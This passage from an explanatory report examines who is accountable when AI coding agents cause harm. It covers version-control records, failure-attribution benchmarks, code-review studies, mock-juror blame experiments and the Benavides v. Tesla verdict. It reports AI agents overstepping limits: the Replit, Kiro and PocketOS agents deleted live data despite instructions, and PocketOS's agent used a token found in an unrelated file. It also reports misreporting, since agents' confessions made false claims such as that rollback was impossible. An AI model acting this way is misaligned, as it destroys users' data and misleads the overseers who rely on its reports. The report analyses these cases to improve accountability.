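If a harmful deletion gets past the pharmacy's limits, someone has to find out which decision caused it. Since long before AI, programmers have used version control software that records every change to their code and who made it, so a team can often trace a fault to a single line and the colleague who wrote it. Coding agents make these records harder to interpret. In the best-known accidents, the agent also sent its harmful command directly to a live system, where the code's history would not show it.

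### Authors, reviewers and approvals

Most teams use Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit holds a set of changes, the author's name, the date and a short message about the purpose. A programmer who finds a faulty line can look up the commit that last changed it. If she knows only that a feature used to work, Git can help her find the commit that broke it by repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining history, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 commits.

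On a hosting site such as GitHub, the author usually proposes commits in a pull request, a page where colleagues read, comment on and approve the changes. Merging the pull request adds the changes to the shared code. Deployment then releases that code to customers, and the deployment system keeps its own log.

Commit and approval records always had gaps. Git accepts whatever author name a user types unless the team requires cryptographic signatures, and an approval proves only that somebody clicked a button. But investigators could question the person named, who could often remember what the change was for.

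| Record | A model suggests a line | An agent opens a pull request | An agent merges and deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The engineer who accepted the line | The agent's account, or the engineer whose login it uses | The agent's account, or the engineer whose login it uses |
| Reviewer | A colleague | A colleague, or the engineer who set the task | Another program, or nobody |
| Approval | A person's decision on this change | A person's decision on this change | A setting that someone chose earlier |
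| Commit history | The line, usually with no trace of the model | The change, often without the request behind it | The change, without the setting that let it through |

When a model only suggests code, the commit history lists the engineer as the author, which is fair because she chose to use the suggestion. But if the model gives forty engineers the same bad line, the history contains forty apparently unrelated mistakes. When an agent merges and deploys code itself, every change still has an author and a date, but the last human decision may have been to choose a setting months earlier.

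### Three deletions

Most of what the public knows about the three incidents comes from people with an interest in where the blame falls. Fortune (2025) drew on posts by Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out Replit's coding agent. The Financial Times relied on Amazon employees for its February 2026 story about Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, and Amazon disputed the story. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its founder, Jer Crane, gave his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, little more than a day after the data was deleted. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, which hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

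| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during a code freeze, and do nothing without approval | Resolve a problem in a live system | Do a routine task in a test environment, without guessing |
| Permission | Access to the live database | The engineer's own permissions, broader than expected | A token that worked across the whole hosting account |
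| Missing safeguard | Separate databases for development and live use | A second person's approval | A confirmation or delay before deletion |
| First public account of blame | Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring orders | Employees blamed unsupervised use of AI, and Amazon blamed "user error" | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway |
| What later evidence supported | The agent had access it did not need, and the data was recoverable | Access was too broad and review was missing | The token was too powerful and deletion was immediate, but narrower tokens existed and the data was recoverable |

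Replit's agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his posts in LatestLY. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. That fix works even if the model follows instructions no better than before, which supports the view that the permission was the main problem.

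Kiro was working on a system that shows Amazon's cloud customers their costs. According to the Financial Times, its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that someone had misconfigured an access role and that any tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about it.

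The employees' account supports Amazon on the access role, since they said Kiro had the same permissions as its operator. But Amazon's comparison with other tools is limited, because an ordinary script deletes an environment when someone has written that command, whereas Kiro selected the deletion itself. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but did not explain whether the engineer had approved this deletion or had switched the requests off, which would be different mistakes. "User error" could mean an error by the engineer or by whoever set up the role, so Amazon's explanation does not identify a person. Amazon was the developer, the deployer and the user's employer, so where the fault lay would not change who paid. But Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, which gives it a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

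The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident involving another of Amazon's AI tools. The newspaper quoted Amazon as blaming user error "in both instances", but Amazon later said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected its cloud business. These statements are compatible if the earlier incident happened inside Amazon and didn't reach customers, which is roughly what Amazon had told the newspaper.

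At PocketOS, the agent was working in a test environment when a credential failed. It found a token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the agent used it to delete a storage volume in about nine seconds. The volume held the live database and its backups. The next morning, car rental companies had customers at the counter but no record of recent bookings.

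Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including one for a single project, but admitted that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Crane still had a point, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ only in where they work. He does not mention one limited to a single kind of operation, such as managing web addresses. He also disclosed that Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its programming interface (API) deleted at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway also recovered the data, so the loss was much smaller than Crane had feared.

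At least three changes would each have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent could not read it, Cursor could have made its agent ask first, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. Investigators can trace the loss to one call to Railway's API, but not to one person.

### When a rule and a permission conflict

Lemkin and Crane had each given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion, but a permission allowed it in both cases. A model processes an instruction along with everything else in the conversation and might not follow it. Crane concluded that a model's instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

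The conflict also complicates fault. A written rule against deletions helps the deployer show that it took some care. But the rule also proves that the deployer foresaw the danger, so an injured customer could ask why it left the agent able to delete. The audit trails that Ferguson relies on therefore need to cover permissions as well as instructions.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

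When Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion, the agent listed rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing.

A language model produces these apparent admissions in the same way as any other text, by continuing the conversation. By then the conversation contains the rules, the deletion and an angry question from the user, so an apology that lists the rules is a likely continuation, whatever caused the deletion.

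Investigators can check some of such a confession. They can use Railway's log to confirm the command, and the agent's session record to see whether it opened Railway's documentation. Both records are good evidence even without a confession. Investigators have no such evidence for the claims about guessing and panicking.

An agent that confesses can also be wrong about facts that are easy to check, as Replit's agent was about the rollback. The PocketOS agent said it had violated a rule against destructive Git commands, which it quoted, but it had called a hosting company's API, which is not a Git command. Its claim was therefore not quite accurate, although a sensible employee would have understood the purpose of the rule. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such statements.

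People misremember their motives too, but a lawyer can question an engineer about what she knew, compare her answers with her old emails and ask a court to punish her if she lied.

### Finding the failing step automatically

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could find the agent and the step responsible for a failure. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together, and labelled the responsible agent and step for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. At the pharmacy, that would be the step where the model concluded that nothing used the column, even if it deleted the column five steps later.

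Models have improved a great deal on this benchmark, Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) presents a tool built specifically for coding agents. The tool starts from the failed test, hides output that looks irrelevant and lets a model reopen the hidden parts when it needs them.

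| Test | Average steps in a log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best method in 2025 | mixed lengths | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short logs, 2026 | 9 | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long logs, 2026 | 29 | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| TrajAudit on coding runs, 2026 | 52 | only one agent | up to 56% |

An investigator who relied on these tools would still often blame the wrong step. TrajAudit correctly explained the cause in 52.9 percent of cases. A model that read the whole coding log at once found the right step in only 24.5 percent, so organising the evidence accounted for much of the improvement. The results on the long Who&When logs are a rough estimate at best, because the percentages imply a test set of only 28 logs, and the best and worst commercial models differ by four logs.

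*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that identifying the step that caused a failure was much harder than identifying the agent responsible, with every method tested. The pharmacy has only one agent, so identifying the agent does not help it.

Real incidents may be even harder to trace. Wang and colleagues started with 500 coding runs and kept 102, after removing ambiguous tasks and runs that failed more than one test. They checked 30 of their labels by correcting the step they had blamed and letting the agent continue, and all 30 runs then succeeded. This is good evidence that the blamed steps contributed to the failures, though correcting other steps might have worked too.

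Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, contains 12,326 failures, each made by inserting one error into a successful run, according to *ReCast* (2026). This makes the right answer more certain, but inserted errors can leave clues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that models trained on the benchmark's labels had learned to look for the point where one agent's reasoning stopped. They beat GPT-4.1, an older model, by 41 points, but adding more reasoning after that point lowered their scores by up to 99 points.

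Some of the difficulty may lie in getting a model to output what it has computed. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the failing step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14 percent. Better ways to read activations might therefore help investigators, though the study did not test this on large commercial models.

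These benchmarks limit the search for the error to the agent's run. A perfect tool might point to the moment the PocketOS agent picked up the token, but it would not identify who left the token in the file or who at Railway decided that its API should delete data without a delay.

### What reviewers still read

If investigators struggle to trace errors afterwards, it matters more that reviewers catch them first. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The researchers attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but cannot tell how much of the rest AI caused.

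Human review did not keep up:

- The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.
- The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.
- The share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The company's total volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. Because review coverage also fell, about nine times as many pull requests went through without human review. Half of all pull requests continued to get a human approval with no comment. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, but the record would look the same if they had not read it.

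The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and the share stayed low because total pull requests grew faster. The revert rate also misses bugs that nobody has noticed and bugs that a team fixes with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He and colleagues found no excess of bug fixes soon after AI-written changes, but they could not check whether the fixes were to the same files. The company's AI label may also have skewed toward safer changes.

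Reverting the code would not fix the pharmacy's problem, because it would not restore the column's data. If the team restored the data from a backup instead, the incident would not appear in the revert rate.

Other studies suggest that some errors appear only later. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes *ChainSWE*, a 2026 benchmark in which agents fixed a series of bugs in the same project. They fixed 58.9 percent when they began each task with correct code, but 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier work. An investigator who looked only at the change that failed could therefore blame the wrong one. However, He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which later developers had no more trouble maintaining code written with AI help than other code.

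Open-source AI projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that people wrote fewer review comments per line as leading projects produced more code. The rate was far lower for automated accounts in a fleet.

### Rules that name a person

The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, requires a named human to take responsibility for every contribution. Since 2004, contributors have added a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code. They may use AI assistance, but an AI agent may not add that line. The human who submits the code must review it, sign it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI model. The maintainers who pass the change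 along add their own sign-offs, so the history also shows its route into the kernel.

QEMU, which makes software for simulating computers, adopted a stricter policy in 2025 and declined AI-generated contributions. Its developers doubted that anyone could honestly certify where such code came from while its copyright status was unsettled.

Hosting platforms focus on who may approve a change. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, the agent could open pull requests but not approve or merge them. If a project required an approval, the person who had given the agent the task could not provide it. Without this rule, one engineer could request, approve and merge a change without anyone else seeing it. After the Kiro incident, Amazon similarly made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

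The kernel's rule establishes who answers for a change, while GitHub's rule brings in a second person to check it. A project can use both, but its administrators decide whether to require approvals at all. Neither rule would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which never submitted a change for review. Both rules can also turn a busy reviewer into a moral crumple zone if she has to sign for more code than she can read.

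Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether the responsible people understand what they have approved. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the team to explain its design and behaviour without help from AI. If nobody could, the team would have to stop that work until somebody understood it. The proposal is for AI research laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Such audits would take time, but approval alone does not show that the approver understood the work.

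### What a log must contain

To find someone at fault, investigators need to know what that person knew, what she decided and whether a different decision would have prevented the harm. A list of the agent's commands is not enough. The log also needs:

- the user's request and the written rules in force, with the exact version of the model and the tool around it
- each command, its result and the time
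- a separate identity for the agent, so that its acts do not appear under an engineer's name
- the credential it used, who granted it, for what purpose and with what limits
- the approval settings, and who last changed them
- what a human approver saw before saying yes, and how long she had to read it.

Several of these were disputed after the three deletions. A record of the approval settings would show whether the engineer using Kiro had switched off its requests for authorisation. A record of how PocketOS created its token would show which choices Railway offered and what warnings it gave.

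Even a complete log may not establish the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that investigators cannot tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened before it. They want investigators to restore the system to a moment before the failure, change one thing and let the agent continue.

Suppose the pharmacy's engineer had written in her request that inactive columns are usually useless. Investigators could restore a copy of the database and run the agent 20 times with that sentence and 20 times without it. If the agent deleted the column in 18 of the runs with the sentence and 3 of the runs without it, her wording was probably a cause. If it deleted the column just as often without the sentence, they would need to look for another cause. In a separate test, they could give the agent a record of which programs read the column, to find out whether better information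 from the pharmacy could have prevented the error.

This works only if the restored system behaves like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from a snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But the copies differed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the snapshot included it, every copy matched the original.

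The differences did not change the final result in any of the 24 cases, and nobody has measured how much they would matter with a real model. Exact replay may also be impossible for a model that runs on its developer's servers, so investigators would have to compare rates over many runs, as in the pharmacy example. The developer would need to keep the old version of the model available, which a deployer could require in its contract.

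The deployer should also store the log where the agent cannot change it. PocketOS's volume backups were in the same volume as its database, and the call that deleted the database also made the backups unavailable. A log stored in that volume would have become unavailable too.

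## How do jurors and courts divide the blame?

Even with a complete log, someone has to divide the fault among the parties, and in an American civil trial that is usually the jury. Each of the three views works in court only if jurors assign fault roughly as it assumes. The first assumes they will blame whoever put the system to work, the second that they will blame the maker instead, and the third that they can find a human who made the decision. Researchers have used short fictional cases, known as vignettes, to test how people divide blame, and in August 2025 a Miami jury had to divide it for a Tesla crash.

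### Who chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user and an AI system that both played a part in hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the blame of each from 0 to 100, and the two scores did not have to add up to 100. In one experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions:

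| Version | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal (money) and the means (hacking) | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Most of the blame moved to the AI once it chose the means, and letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. The AI carried out the hacking in all three versions, so the experiment isolates the effect of who chose the means. It does not test the step from advising to acting, because an advisory system can also choose the means.

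The user's intentions also differ between the versions. In the first he orders a crime, while in the second he asks for money and may have expected something legal. This difference probably explains some of the 37-point fall in his blame.

Another experiment reversed the roles, which makes it closer to a test of advice. The AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did it without help. Participants gave the person about 87 points of blame and the AI about 57. When the AI chose the goal and the means and also did the hacking, the person got 49 points and the AI 73. If the comparison holds, people blame the human almost 40 points less when the AI carries out the act itself.

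The person also received almost as much blame for following the AI's instruction as for thinking of the crime themselves. When the AI asked only for money and the person came up with hacking, the person's blame was about 94, seven points higher than when the AI gave the instruction to hack.

These comparisons are rough because different people rated each version and because anyone who hacks a bank knows it is wrong. The pharmacy's engineer does not know that the suggested command will spoil the insulin, so jurors would presumably rate her blame below 87.

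Carro and Lagnado then added a developer to the story. The developer received about 78 points of blame when it had ignored its own tests showing that the AI could attack banks, and about 82 when it had skipped the tests. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. These results support the second view's claim that people will hold a maker responsible, but they cover only careless makers. Neither version included a developer that had done everything properly, which is the case strict liability is meant for.

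The last experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the means, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. This should worry anyone who relies on such ratings, because a lawyer might be able to reduce a client's share of the fault just by describing the software in more detail.

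### Where the AI's share goes

A court cannot make software pay, so the blame that people give to an AI has to shift to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this shift with 199 American mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. Each juror read two of four stories about accidental harm. In one, a man with kidney problems was harmed after following an AI's weight-loss plan. In another, an AI system deleted business data from a server whose manager had ignored two emails recommending backups.

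The mock jurors first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) offers a likely reason why only some did. It found that people blame a machine as much as they blame the humans if they consider it a suitable target, and otherwise choose not to blame it.

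Participants blamed the AI in 37.1 percent of their judgements about the deleted data but in only 9.5 percent of those about the diet plan. The AI acted in the first story and only advised in the second, but Nguyen and colleagues also had the company help cause the data loss and gave it no part in the diet story. Either difference could explain the result.

The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. The researchers use the term "blame leakage" for any part of the AI's share that moves to the user or the victim instead of to the company behind the AI.

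Three participants show the possibilities. In their story, an editor put an author's unpublished manuscript into an AI system, which later revealed it. All three began by giving the author 10 percent of the fault, the company 40, the editor 35 and the AI 15. Suppose the author lost $100,000 and each party pays only its own share. Their second answers would have these results:

| What happened to the AI's 15 percent | Author bears | Company pays | Editor pays |
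|---|---|---|---|
| The company took all of it | $10,000 | $55,000 | $35,000 |
| All three shares grew in proportion | $12,000 | $47,000 | $41,000 |
| The author and the editor took it, and more | $25,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |

In the last row, the company pays less than the $40,000 its original share implied, and the author is $15,000 worse off than in the first row. If the editor has no money, the author collects only $30,000. Under joint and several liability, a rule that lets a victim collect everything owed from any one defendant at fault, the author could get the full $75,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this rule when an AI company and a user have both been careless. Even under this rule, victims cannot collect damages for the part of the blame that has shifted to them.

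The rate of leakage depends on how much of the AI's share of the blame the company should absorb. If it should absorb all of it, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgements that had given the AI some fault. If proportional growth in the shares is acceptable, blame leaked in 26 of 95. The second figure is better evidence of a distortion because simple rescaling cannot produce it. Those 26 are only about 7 percent of all the judgements that passed the checks, so leakage looks like a real problem for some victims but not a general feature of AI cases.

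Small shifts in blame can still matter greatly, because in some states a victim who bears half the fault or more recovers nothing. On a $100,000 loss, raising the victim's share of the fault from 49 to 50 percent cuts the recovery from $51,000 to nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants a rule with a threshold of this kind and gave them a calculator that showed the financial result of each division of blame. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50 percent to 49 and gave almost the same explanation as before. But participants who had learned the rule moved the victim's share across the threshold in only 10 of 258 judgements, compared with 3 of 131 among those who had not. If real jurors behave like this, they will rarely adjust their percentages so that a victim can receive compensation.

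### Following advice and overruling it

When an AI only advises, the legal question usually concerns the person who followed or ignored the advice. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two surveys of about 200 Americans each, based on real bail cases from Florida. In one survey, an AI or a human advised the judge, while in the other, an AI or a human judge made the decision.

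Participants blamed the AI and the human about equally, both as advisers and as decision-makers. The gaps were 0.11 and 0.03 points on a seven-point scale, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants saw humans as having more authority, however, by 0.75 and 0.89 points. The survey on advisers included no questions about the judge who took the advice, so it does not show how much blame a human loses by handing over the decision.

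Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, had 300 participants read about a legal decision that went wrong because nobody gave enough weight to mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI on a seven-point scale. The human's rating was 5.56 when the AI only searched documents, 4.44 when it recommended an outcome, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis and the human checked for obvious procedural errors. The AI's rating rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and then to 4.76.

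A person had the final say in all three versions, so responsibility moved towards the AI before it could act. Two-thirds of the fall in the human's score came when the AI began to make recommendations. This fits the automation experiments in which people became worse at taking over once a system selected the action. But each successive version also gave the reviewer fewer chances to inspect and correct the work, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of this from the effect of the AI's growing role.

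Ratings cost participants nothing, so they may be a poor guide to what people would do with real money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 Americans spend up to 20 points, worth real money, to fine people who had kept a payment instead of sharing it with a charity.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on fining people who had received no advice. If the person had followed advice to be selfish, the average fell by about a fifth, to 4.35 points for human advice and 4.33 for AI advice. Participants considered people more responsible when they had followed an AI rather than a human, but did not fine them more.

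Overruling good advice can be expensive. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI*, in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case it was bleeding in a patient's brain. Chance decided which version each participant read:

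- With no AI in the story, just over 56 percent sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleeding too, 50 percent did.
- When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, almost 75 percent did.

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleeding, the share of participants who sided with the patient against the radiologist fell from half to a third once they learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise tend to imagine that AI "gets everything perfect". Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the reactions of nearly 300 jurors in a later mock trial also depended on how the radiologist had used the AI.

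Doctors may fare no better when other doctors judge them. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. In the experiment's scenario, a cancer patient came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of chemotherapy.

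When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated the reasonableness of accepting its advice at 5.45 out of 7 and of rejecting it at 4.74. German physicians gave ratings of 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, every group rated accepting and rejecting the advice similarly. Accepting the AI's advice was therefore never clearly the worse choice for the doctor, even when it meant departing from standard care.

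This is a problem for the third view, which relies on a reviewer who is willing to say no. Suppose the pharmacy's model proposes an urgent repair and the engineer doubts it and refuses. If the database then fails, the log will show that the model was right and that she overruled it. If she approves a bad command, she can say that she followed the system. Jurors who reason like these participants would give her a legal incentive to approve, on top of any automation bias. The pharmacy could reduce that incentive by recording how often its model is wrong, so that her lawyer can show the jury its error rate.

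### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Vignettes are a good way to find out which details change people's judgements, because researchers assign the versions at random. They are a poor guide to the percentages of blame a jury would choose. Participants accept the stated facts, spend a few minutes on them and answer alone, while jurors hear rival experts, argue about what happened and know that their answer has consequences.

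Experiments disagree on whether the machine gets more or less blame when it shares control of a car with a human. Nguyen and colleagues note that Awad and colleagues (2020) found less blame for the machine when both drivers made a mistake, while Franklin and colleagues (2021) found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested.

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put most of the fault on the human driver. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

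Tesla argued that the distracted driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). It also pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers use it on roads like this one. In effect, they blamed Tesla for not building in a pre-set limit on where drivers could use it. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that their lead lawyer also told the jury the name "Autopilot" showed that Tesla was willing to mislead people.

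The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which an expert working for them later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake and had not believed the data was there. No vignette includes a dispute like this, because readers are told what the car and the driver did. A jury that suspects a company of concealing evidence may judge the rest of its case more harshly.

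On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, which left 67 percent for McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the damages against Tesla:

| Award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
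| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. It makes up less than a fifth of what Tesla was ordered to pay, and the rest is punitive damages. Researchers who ask mock jurors only for percentages of fault would therefore miss most of what this verdict cost the company.

Jurors do not have to publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much weight they gave to the name, the missing limit or the recovered data. The verdict only partly matches either of the first two views. The jury rejected Tesla's argument that it was not liable because a person was supposed to be watching, but it did not hold the company mainly responsible for a car that was steering itself either. McGee was also unusually easy to blame. A jury might divide the fault differently if the driver had been watching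 the road and had misunderstood what the car could detect.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several outside groups filed arguments supporting Tesla on 9 July. The appeal is listed as pending on the case page of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby. The Chamber objects that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry.

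Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible and Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first reason is weak, because the jury's percentages compare how much each party contributed to the crash, while punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved. A company could behave very badly and still contribute less to a particular crash than a driver searching for his phone. Whether Tesla's conduct was reprehensible is a real dispute.

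The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

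## Does users' trust follow the system's reliability?

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* gave its verdict more than six years after the crash. In the meantime, drivers had to decide how closely to watch their cars, mostly from their own experience. Human oversight depends on people trusting a system less when it performs worse.

### What people say and what they allow

In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent of developers said they used AI tools or planned to, but 46 percent distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output and 33 percent trusted it. A programmer can use a tool she distrusts if she checks its work, but a survey is a poor way to find out whether she does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites eye-tracking evidence of a gap between what code reviewers intend and what they do. Developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written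 but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

People who expect a system to be equally reliable can still differ in how much they delegate to it. In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021), Americans played investment games with human and algorithmic fund managers whose returns were almost identical. In each round, participants forecast the fund's return and then decided whether to invest. They differed both in how well they expected the algorithm to do and in how good a forecast they needed before trusting the algorithm with money, and these two differences were uncorrelated.

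Two engineers at the pharmacy could therefore agree that the model gets one command in a hundred wrong but disagree about whether to give it a login. The reliability people require can also depend on things unrelated to performance. Participants whose first manager happened to be an algorithm demanded less of algorithms afterwards.

### Algorithms that advise and algorithms that perform

Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, reviewed 84 experiments from 29 publications on algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer a human even when an algorithm does the job better. One factor they examined was the algorithm's agency, meaning whether it is advisory and makes recommendations a person can ignore, or "performative" and does the task itself. According to Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Offloading under cognitive load*, the review found that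 people are more likely to be averse to performative algorithms than to advisory ones.

That may not mean people become more careful when a system gains the ability to act, because "performative" covers more than the acting systems discussed here. Wahn and colleagues' examples include an algorithm that forecasts students' grades and one that makes art or music. Someone who finds a computer's painting less authentic than a person's may still let a computer renew her prescriptions.

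Wahn and colleagues tested 52 students, who had to track moving dots on a screen. In the first experiment, students working alone tried to track an average of 3.4 of the six targets. When a computer could track whatever they left, they kept an average of 2.7 for themselves. A second group also handed over only part of the work, even though they had been told in advance that the computer never made mistakes, so distrust does not explain the result very well. The researchers suggest that the students may have wanted to avoid boredom, or felt they should do the task they were being paid for.

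### Giving up the final say

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, tested the move from advice to action more directly. Participants chose between an algorithm and a human expert, each of which either left them the final say or made the decision for them. In the investment version, if participants gave up the final say, the money would be transferred automatically from their bank account. The options also differed in the quality of the result. Investments had an expected return of 3 or 21 percent, and dating matches were 75 or 95 percent accurate.

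Participants rated their preference from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The table shows how many points the algorithm gained from each advantage.

| Experiment | Better result | Participant keeps the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing, imagined | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Investing £1 of real money | 2.0 | no significant effect |
| Finding a date, imagined | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The paper's abstract gives 841 participants, but the three samples it describes add up to 631. In all three, people were willing to give up control for a better outcome, and how much better it had to be depended on the decision. They cared a lot about controlling whom they would date and very little about controlling an investment. The experiment with real money is better evidence of how people behave, but nobody had more than £1 at stake, and people might guard their savings more carefully.

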